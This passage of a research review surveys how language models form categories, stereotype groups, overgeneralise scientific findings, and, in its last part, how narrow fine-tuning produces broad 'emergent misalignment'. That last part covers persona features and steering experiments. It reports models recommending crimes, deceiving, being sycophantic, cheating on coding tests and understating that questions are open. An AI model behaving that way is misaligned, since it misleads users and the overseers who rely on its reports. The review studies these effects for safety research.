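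cost = I(X; C) + β × spread.

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, so ten equal clusters give log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centroid of its cluster. The researchers set β, the weight on the spread, to 1 and added the two quantities for the human categories and for k-means clusters in each model's embeddings. The models' clusters had a lower total for every number of clusters tried.

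The comparison favours the models. K-means reduces the spread, which is the second term of the cost, in the same embeddings that the cost uses. The human categories come from people who never saw those embeddings. For example, suppose a model's embeddings are single numbers, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the dog at 4 and the penguin at 5. An embedding based on people's judgments might instead put the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the dog at 4 and the bat at 5.

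| Grouping | Cost in the model's embedding | Cost in people's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat; dog and penguin | **1.25** | 5.25 |
| Robin and penguin; dog and bat | 5.25 | **1.25** |

Both groupings use one bit, and each scores lower than the other in the space it was fitted to. The lower score of the models' clusters therefore adds little to the earlier finding that they don't fully match human categories, and it doesn't show that people's concepts are less compressed or richer in meaning. The balance between bits and spread is also arbitrary, because doubling every number in an embedding would quadruple the spread without changing any group.

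Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are proxies that don't capture everything about human concepts. They also found no correlation between how efficiently a model compresses concepts and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and took this as a sign that efficient compression isn't what makes a model capable. Conklin (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, reports that how close a model's compression is to optimal predicts its scores on many benchmarks. The two results needn't conflict, since Conklin treats the whole of training as compression, while Shani and colleagues measured clusters of single words.

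### Colour names

Colour allows a fairer comparison, because researchers can measure error in a space based on human perception. Zaslavsky's group found that, in that space, human colour vocabularies are close to the best possible trade-off between bits and accuracy. Studies of words for household objects and personal pronouns have found the same. People's categories look efficient when researchers measure error by human standards, which is another reason to doubt that their apparent inefficiency in the models' embeddings reveals something about human concepts.

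In a 2026 study, Imel and Zaslavsky had 39 models name 330 colours using English terms. The models received each colour as three numbers or, if they could process images, as a coloured square. Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 came close to the way English speakers divide the colours. Many other models used simpler naming systems, despite training on vast amounts of English. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually did better, but Llama 3.3 70B was both and still matched English poorly.

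A model could do well on this test by repeating what it had read about colours. The researchers therefore ran a version of Martin and colleagues' telephone game, using colours instead of aliens. They gave a model examples of colours with randomly assigned invented names, such as "tovo", and had it name all 330 colours. The prompt represented each colour as numbers, which it called "features", and never mentioned colour. A sample of the model's answers became the examples for the next round.

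In all four large models tested, the random names turned into orderly categories that were close to the best possible trade-off after about four rounds. Shifting Gemini's categories around the colour wheel made them less efficient, so the original categories fitted the actual structure of colour. This check gave less clear evidence for the other three models.

Only Gemini produced systems as varied in complexity as those of human languages. The other models ended up with simple ones. This may be because models compress more than people do, but the task also demands a lot of in-context learning. In the hardest condition, a model had to learn 14 names from 84 examples, and most models moved to a simple system at once. They may have simplified because they couldn't make use of so many examples, much as a learner with little memory keeps fewer clusters.

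### What the training text contributes

A person who knows that aeroplanes are fast also knows that this is true of red ones and false of broken ones. *LECAT* tests whether language models can adjust a belief about a category in this way. For this test, Mun, Sap and Elazar assembled 199 pairs, each with a category and a feature. They took 100 from earlier studies of people: 50 about objects (lemons are yellow), 34 stereotypes about nationalities (the Japanese are hardworking) and 16 about gender (men are childish). The other 99 pairs used features that models often produced.

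For each pair, they gave a model the beginning of a sentence and recorded how likely it was to continue with the feature:

score = log p(feature) − log p(likeliest next word).

If the model gives "fast" a probability of 5 per cent and its most likely word 20 per cent, the score is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4. A score of 0 means the feature is the most likely continuation. The test is whether the scores for different sentences are in the right order. The researchers ran it on ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and on two sizes of OLMo 3. Both model families have public training data.

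| "Fast" should score higher after | than after | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| "Airplanes with strong engines are" | "Airplanes are" | 81.9% in the smallest model, 49.7% in the largest |
| "Airplanes are" (or about equal) | "Red airplanes are" | 71.4% in the smallest model, 95.5% in two of the larger ones |
| "Red airplanes are" | "Airplanes with broken engines are" | 45–58% at every size |
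| "Airplanes with broken engines are" | "Slow airplanes are" | 10–24% at every size |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The second row is evidence that larger models extend a feature to irrelevant variants more reliably, but a model can pass this comparison without doing so, because it only has to score the plain sentence at least as high as the variant. A model that had memorised "airplanes are fast" and was unsure about red ones would also pass. The first row suggests that memorisation is part of the explanation, because larger models increasingly preferred the plain sentence even to one that gave a good reason for the aeroplane to be fast. The researchers also suspect this.

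To find out where the differences come from, they classified thousands of passages from the training data by how they expressed each pair. A passage might state the general claim, describe one member with the feature, mention an exception, or give a reason the feature holds or fails. Models tended to be more flexible about a pair when more passages gave a reason for the feature, and less flexible when more passages simply stated it. Two thirds of the passages linking blueberries with being rich in antioxidants were plain statements, compared with a median of under 1 per cent, and this was one of the pairs that models adjusted worst. Another was the Japanese and hard work, in both families. But the correlations were weak, at most 0.21, and few were statistically reliable.

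The researchers therefore trained a model of 68 million weights from scratch on simple children's stories, so that they could control all its training data about two invented categories. They added sentences about *valins*, who are poor, and *pezzdens*, which are fast, and trained different copies of the model on different kinds of sentence.

| Sentences about the invented categories | Plain claim at least equal to irrelevant variant | Strengthening context above plain claim | All four comparisons |
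|---|---|---|---|
| The plain claim, repeated | 90% | 3% | 47% |
| Individual members with the feature | 56% | 29% | 45% |
| Reasons why the feature holds or fails | 35% | 62% | 49% |

Repetition taught the model the claim but made it almost completely insensitive to contexts that should have strengthened it. Sentences with reasons did the opposite. A model that read every kind of sentence did best overall, at 51 per cent, and ordering the kinds from easy to hard instead of mixing them didn't help. A model that read only about exceptions did worst and mostly lost the general claim, which isn't surprising, since nothing it read had stated that claim.

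Repetition had a large effect on the strengthening comparison, and because the researchers changed the training text themselves, this is much better evidence than the correlations. Mixed sentences had an overall advantage of only about four percentage points over repetition. This result comes from a very small model and two invented categories, and the researchers estimated its uncertainty by comparing different moments in training, which doesn't show how much it would vary if they trained the model again. Even mixed training seldom taught a model to distinguish a weakened claim from a contradicted one. In every version, "fast" scored higher after a mention of a broken engine than after the word "slow" at most 13 per cent of the time.

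## When do language models overgeneralise about people and findings?

Models larger than the one Mun, Sap and Elazar trained also overgeneralise about real groups of people and scientific results. They can exaggerate differences between groups, portray members of a group as too alike, link groups with stereotyped traits, and summarise findings more broadly than the original papers do.

### Exaggerated differences

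Bordalo and colleagues found that Americans place the two political sides further apart than they are. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether language models do the same. They had six models from 2023 and 2024 place the parties on ten issues from the election survey that Bordalo's group used.

The researchers estimated k, the number in Bordalo's formula that measures how much beliefs exaggerate the difference between two groups. The table shows what their estimates would mean if Republicans truly averaged 4.5 on some issue and Democrats 3.5.

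| Who places the parties | k | Republicans | Democrats | Believed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey participants | 0.44 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

All six models exaggerated more than people did. The estimates varied widely around the averages, so the small difference between Llama 3 8B and people means little. A party can also be more extreme than its supporters, but that affects people's answers as much as the models'. The evidence that representativeness causes the exaggeration is weaker. The theory predicts that models will lean towards a party's most distinctive answers, but GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B did not do this for Republicans.

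Jeoung and colleagues tried three remedies: explaining the bias before the question, explaining it afterwards and asking for a revised answer, and asking the model for its reasons. They measured how strongly a model tied each party to its most distinctive answer, relative to how common that answer really is. For GPT-4 this fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, closer to the survey's value of 18. But Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B started at 11, below the survey's value, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate belief.

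Newer models also exaggerate, though this depends on what the prompt contains. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, gave models written profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people. The profiles said that respondents loved any party or public figure they had rated 90 or more out of 100, and hated any they had rated 10 or less. The simulated people's ratings of their own party and the opposing one were 15 points further apart than the real respondents' ratings. Deleting the lines about love and hate removed this extra gap.

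Deleting those lines didn't change other answers. Simulated Democrats still called all Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and simulated Republicans said the same about Democrats, until the researchers also deleted the line naming the person's party. No version of the profiles matched all the real data. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5.4 mini and small models from Google and Mistral behaved similarly.

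### Members of a group who sound alike

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey participants. For *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked four models in the summer of 2023 to speak as members of 16 American groups, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some of whom wrote as members of a group while others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

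For each answer from a model, the researchers used embeddings to find the nearest answer by a member of the group and the nearest by an outsider. They also used five other measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for a question about life in the group and 48 for two political questions. The table shows how often the models' answers were reliably closer to the outsiders' answers.

| Group | Life in the group | Political questions |
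|---|---|---|
| White people | 96% | 31% |
| People with impaired vision | 75% | 56% |
| Non-binary people | 67% | 67% |

These groups had the clearest results on the first question. The models leaned neither way when asked to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase one positively. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as someone with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

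All four models also gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only three of the five possible positions. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to those of group members, but it helped much less with white people.

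Studies from 2026 still report this lack of variety. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked how much the simulated people varied. Most of those that checked found less variety than in real populations. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (September 2026) reports that models largely preserve the link between well-being and social and economic position but shrink the differences in well-being between people. A simulation can therefore get the averages right but badly misestimate how many people are unusually unhappy.

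In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that simulated people became less distinct when their descriptions were more detailed. In a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, the average distance between the embeddings of different profiles fell from 14.4 when the profiles gave only age and gender to 5.9 when they were most detailed. In marketing tasks, the simple profiles predicted behaviour with 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 per cent for detailed customer profiles defined by experts.

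Those details were mostly invented combinations of attributes. A real person's answers help more. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated people varied more on all four scales tested when the model received someone's survey answers as well as their demographic details. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) also reports substantial gains for frontier models given real answers from the same survey. But individuals remain hard to predict. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) cites a large test of "digital twins", which are models given extensive data about particular people. The twins' answers to new questions correlated at only about 0.20 with those of the people they imitated.

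### Hidden associations

A model can refuse to endorse a stereotype and still use it. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; a version appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues first tested for open bias. When a question didn't give enough information to say which of two people had done something, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 per cent of the time.

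They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with traits. A model received a shuffled list of words and had to write one of two names or group labels after each. In one test, half the words were sciences and half were humanities. The score is

bias = (share of the girl's words that are humanities) + (share of the boy's words that are sciences) − 1.

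GPT-4 typically gave the girl seven subjects, five of them humanities, and the boy seven, five of them sciences. Adding the two proportions and subtracting 1 gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In a test of race, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, a score of 1.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family in spring 2024 and found bias in the expected direction for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The larger models tended to be more biased. The study had no human comparison group, because the human test measures reaction times and its scores aren't on the same scale.

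GPT-4's biases appeared in its decisions as well as in its word associations. It was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white one for an executive's. When it did the word task and a decision task in the same prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times higher for each additional point of bias on the word task. Some of that link may come from the model staying consistent with what it had just written. The size of the bias also depended on the form of the question. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, it agreed with 91 per cent of suggestions that a female student study science, and with all suggestions that she study humanities. The gap was much wider when it had to divide the subjects between two people.

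Reasoning before answering reduces the bias in some newer models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with 50 runs each.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
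| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison is between two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude comparison is cleaner because the researchers changed only a setting. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might behave differently.

A follow-up question may also expose the bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word pairings when asked that question. GPT-4 had mostly missed such bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its answers.

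### Summaries broader than the findings

Scientists often limit a conclusion to the people they studied, and summaries can omit that limit. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for conclusions that left out limits on whom a result applied to, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. For example, one article reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on particular treatments. The summary from Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

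The table gives the number of texts with a broad conclusion, out of 100 medical abstracts, for the newer models.

| Source of the text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

With the 20 original abstracts subtracted, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. The Claude models didn't differ reliably from the originals, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly did.

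Peters and Chin-Yee also had human experts' summaries of 100 full medical articles, and these were not reliably broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries from the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek as in the human ones. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 55 per cent of the model summaries would, or 2.7 times as many.

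Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Using a temperature of 0 instead of 0.7 cut those odds by 76 per cent. The test is strict, because it counts "surgery is associated with less cancer" as broader than the same claim with "was", and the researchers didn't judge whether the broader claim was true. Models can look reliable by a looser standard. In *SciZoom* (2026), two raters checked 223 model-written statements of machine-learning papers' contributions and found 92 per cent fully supported and none unsupported.

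Newer models may be more confident in general claims than people are. *Generics in science communication* (February 2026) reports that models rated generic scientific claims more highly than either experts or laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generic sentences for reporting science, while people disfavoured them.

The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from a related task. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (November 2026) took 40 open research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. It tended to make a question sound partly answered by overstating what related papers had established. All six frontier systems had a gap between these two rates, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Among 22 models, the more capable ones judged more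 accurately but had larger gaps.

Models recognised most of their overstatements when Zyskind had them check the full papers separately. When GPT-6 Astra's answers were built from those checks and its own judgment, it plainly said that a question was open 95 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. Its ordinary answers therefore went wrong mainly because it didn't report that the questions were open, even though it could recognise this.

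### Labels that stop exploration

In Bai, Fiske and Griffiths's model, the newcomer to a city starts out knowing nothing about the four groups. A language model usually has expectations from the words alone. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how such expectations affect a language model that has to learn by trial. The model repeatedly chose among three options and saw how many points it got each time. The options always gave 75, 50 and 25 points respectively, so trying each once was enough to find the best.

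Only the names of the options changed. Some were random strings such as "f4tjo5", while others were ranks (Highest, Intermediate, Lowest) or descriptions that implied a value, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing fields. The researchers either matched the names to the payoffs or swapped the names of the best and worst options. The table gives each model's losses when recommending clothes, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

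| Names of the options | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, correct | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, swapped | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Descriptions, correct | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Descriptions, swapped | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

A standard algorithm given only the payoffs scored 0.15. OLMo scored 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option every time because that option was named "Highest". Each choice earned 25 points, so the model had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. When all the payoffs were negative, the models explored much more.

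The models explored slightly more when warned that names might mislead them, and much more when also told to explore. Both prompts usually reduced losses when the names were wrong and increased them when the names were right. Gemini was much less affected than the other models, except by the descriptions of clothes. The researchers ran each condition only ten times, so small differences between scores are unreliable.

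### Which causes can the evidence separate?

The evidence is clearest for the wording of the prompt, because researchers can change a few words without changing the model. Deleting the lines about love and hate removed the excess party feeling, and renaming the options dropped OLMo's score from perfect to the worst possible. But wording can only bring out tendencies that a model already has.

Some of those tendencies probably come from the training text. Wang and colleagues point out that online text rarely states its author's identity, and that outsiders often write the passages that name a group. Their experiment with names fits this explanation, since names accompany an author's own writing more often than group labels do. However, they did not change the training text, whereas Mun, Sap and Elazar did for their invented categories.

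The training objective rewards a model for reproducing the variety in its text, which weakens Wang and colleagues' further argument that training towards the most likely answer causes flattening. Suppose 70 per cent of a group's members write one opinion and 30 per cent another. A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average training penalty of 0.88 bits, while one that predicts 95 and 5 per cent has a penalty of 1.35. Flattening can still arise if the model can't tell which group wrote a passage, or if later training or a low temperature narrows its answers.

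*Preference training*, which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters like, is a plausible cause of that narrowing. Dahiya cites evidence that it sharply reduces the diversity of a model's output, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may reward confident, widely applicable summaries. But one of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested was trained on data without moralising and safety-minded answers, and its responses still varied less than people's, so training on such answers can't be the only cause.

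The effect of preference training on hidden associations is harder to work out. Sun, Mao, Hofmann and Bai concluded in *Aligned but blind* (2025) that alignment increases implicit bias by making models less aware of race. But Apsel and Jones found that reasoning reduced social stereotypes without reducing the good or bad associations of neutral words such as "cause". If reasoning weakened associations in general, it should have reduced both. More likely, reasoning lets a model apply what it learned about avoiding prejudice, in which case preference training would also be part of the remedy. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, with and without reasoning.

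## Why can training on a narrow task change a model's whole behaviour?

Preference training changes a model's answers on many subjects because people rate its answers on many subjects, but fine-tuning on one narrow task can change them just as widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw nobody had asked for. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

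A model is *misaligned* if it acts against the interests or intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. Betley's group called the effect *emergent misalignment*. They measured it by asking open-ended questions and having a second language model score each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. On eight questions the researchers had selected, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

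Training on code was not enough to cause the effect, since models trained on secure code did not show it. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests said the flawed code was for a security course, although the code was nearly the same.

### A familiar kind of character

One explanation is that the examples work as evidence about who is writing. A language model learns from text in the voices of many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training gets it to answer as a helpful assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) summarises this idea, which its proponents call the persona selection model. A *persona* is a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly, such as careless or sycophantic. Code with unrequested security flaws fits a malicious persona better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves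 the model towards that persona, including its other traits. Similarly, someone who catches a new colleague stealing from the till may expect him to lie as well.

The reasoning is the same as in the number game. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that a writer is conscientious rather than malicious. Suppose also that a conscientious writer leaves an unrequested flaw 10% of the time, and a malicious writer 50% of the time. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 5. After three flawed answers, malice is slightly more likely than not, and after five the odds of malice are about 32 to 1. If a teacher had asked for flawed code, both writers would have supplied it, so the odds would not change. Training adjusts weights and doesn't calculate odds like these, but the analogy explains why the stated purpose of the code could matter more than the code itself.

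If this is right, bad answers on other subjects should have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using incorrect answers on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of incorrect answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model was asked for ways to make money quickly and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of that training doesn't fully explain it.

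Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding incorrect answers instead of giving it examples to copy. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information about how a malicious character writes than thousands of example answers do. The researchers concluded that the model probably already had some representation of such a character.

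"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's embeddings before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. The researchers picked out 1,000 features that had become more active and tested each by adding it to the model's embeddings. Ten had strong effects. Adding the strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Costa and Vicente, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text.

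Training on just 200 harmless examples was also enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This is less surprising if the first training moved the model from one familiar persona to another than if it destroyed the model's ability to behave well.

### Removing the persona during training

Features found by comparing a model before and after training might be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. Nadaf therefore looked for the persona in Qwen2.5 14B before it had any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an introduction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the embeddings had to come from the introduction.

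Nadaf did this for four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sport) and found a few directions in the embeddings that captured most of the difference in each. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, but had little in common with the directions for a formal or casual style. Nadaf then removed or added the shared directions and counted misaligned answers.

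| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| Removed the directions from the embeddings throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with random directions removed |
| Removed the same directions from the weight changes | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Added the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | none with a random direction added |

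The first removal and the addition are good evidence that these directions can cause misalignment in this model. The failed removal blocked changes along the persona directions in the *gradient*, the weight changes that training calculates to reduce the error. This had no effect, probably because training could still shift the embeddings along those directions by changing the weights in other ways. The two removals also differed in which weights the researcher allowed to change, so where the directions were removed was not the only difference between them.

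Removing the directions during training had a serious side effect. The model no longer learned to give bad advice even on the subject it trained on. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Removing the directions only after training, while the model was answering, eliminated about 36 per cent of the misalignment, so either the finished model relies partly on something else or removal at that stage is less effective.

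The study only partly supports the idea that purpose matters. The first weight change from insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first change from the same code with a teaching purpose, but the first change from ordinary harmless chat pushed it more than either. After full training, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned with insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent with the teaching version, the reverse of what Betley's group found in GPT-4o.

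### Breadth as a by-product of optimisation

A rival explanation is that training changes whichever weights reduce the error on the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect behaviour elsewhere. This doesn't require the model to infer anything about a writer. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on different narrow tasks converge on a similar representation of misalignment. They argue that being bad in general is a more stable solution than being bad only on the training subject, and that it fits the training examples better. This resembles choosing the shorter description, since "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else".

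Training can produce a model that is misaligned only on the narrow task, but ordinary training tends not to. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites a method that can do this by penalising drift in the model's predictions during training. The same paper reports that some harmful examples cause far more misalignment than others, and that the worst examples for one model are not the worst for another.

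The two accounts are compatible, since a persona that a model already represents could make the broad solution easy to reach. Nadaf thinks the evidence favours inference, partly because the effect of a fixed amount of bad data seemed to spread further when the data covered four subjects instead of one. I would not rely on that result, because the measure includes only the probability of misaligned answers, and the difference between one and four subjects reverses when the probability of good answers is included too.

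### Stories about villains and answers from an assistant

If fine-tuning draws on villains that a model has read about, reading more about villains might have the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They found features that control misalignment in four open models, much as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-4o. Adding one such feature to the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web pages for text that activates these features and found many pages about fictional villains, domination and manipulation.

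They fine-tuned three of the models on this text in two forms. In the first, the human-written pages kept their content and tone, and a language model wrote a question for each page to answer. In the second, a language model wrote a new question and answer inspired by each page.

| Training data for Gemma 3 | Highest rate of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, tidied and paired with questions | 4.6% | 32.1% |
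| New questions and answers inspired by the same pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New questions and answers inspired by random pages | 4.0% | – |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. The new pairs made them misaligned while they still gave sensible answers. Pairs inspired by villainous pages did this more than pairs inspired by random ones, so the subject matter also affects the result. Both the pages and the pairs had questions, so the question format alone can't explain why their effects differed. The difference may come from the way language models write, or from answers that sound like an assistant's.

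Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning links the assistant's role to a persona the model already has. That fits the inference account, because a villainous answer from the assistant is much stronger evidence that the assistant is a villain than a story about a villain is.

### Models that hardly change

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the training subject, and measured each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

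shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 20 per cent of answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, it has risen by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, which counts as a shift of 0.5. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear link to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect a loss of ability, because its scores on ordinary tests also fell by nearly 7 points. The researchers' method fully changed only some of Qwen3.8's layers, which may be why its behaviour barely changed.

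After training on insecure code, the original cause, the eight models scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley's group had selected, but the training still increased discrimination by 0.18. Models with identical scores on these questions often misbehaved in different ways, and the largest gap between two such models on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. So there doesn't seem to be one evil persona that every kind of bad training brings out.

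### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that holds across quite different models. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, and varied the amount of data, the training time and other settings. They then compared how often each model showed the behaviour on the training subject with how often it did so on another subject. The two rates roughly followed

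z(other subject) = α + β × z(training subject),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A straight line explained at least 90 per cent of the variation for all 14 pairs of subjects.

The slope β shows how much a behaviour spreads as the model learns it better. For unsafe answers that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers of the models and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. The table shows what these slopes imply with an illustrative α of −0.8 in both cases.

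| Unsafe answers on the training subject | On the other subject, β = 0.63 | On the other subject, β = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% | 37% |
| 99% | 75% | 52% |

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so it reduced the spread only by making them learn the behaviour less well. Training only later layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers in all ten pairs of subjects, but sycophancy spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers were trained.

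The line is less reliable for a model that the researchers did not use to fit it, explaining a median of 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 per cent in sycophancy. OLMo 3 7B, for example, had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. The relation also does not explain why behaviour spreads.

Developers often train a model with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, such as an instruction to be playful. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every system prompt, and local personas, which apply only under particular ones. If so, training on a narrow task should change the model's behaviour widely when it changes the default persona, but not when it changes only a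 local one.

They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, pairing each behaviour with each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models. One behaviour, mentioning goblins in every answer, was based on a case in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors in a nerdy persona and goblins turned up in unrelated conversations. Before training, they measured how far the embeddings under each system prompt were from those under the default prompt. Behaviours tended to stay more confined to their training prompt when that prompt was farther from the default, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

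An intervention supports the idea better than the correlations do. The researchers first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default, which made the two personas nearly identical. When they then trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt, the gap in sycophancy between that prompt and others fell from 26 points to about 6. They could also confine a behaviour by penalising changes to a reference persona. With this penalty, models cheated on coding tests at most 0.2 per cent of the time, down from between 42 and 55 per cent, and kept the accuracy they had gained from training.

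### Making good behaviour spread

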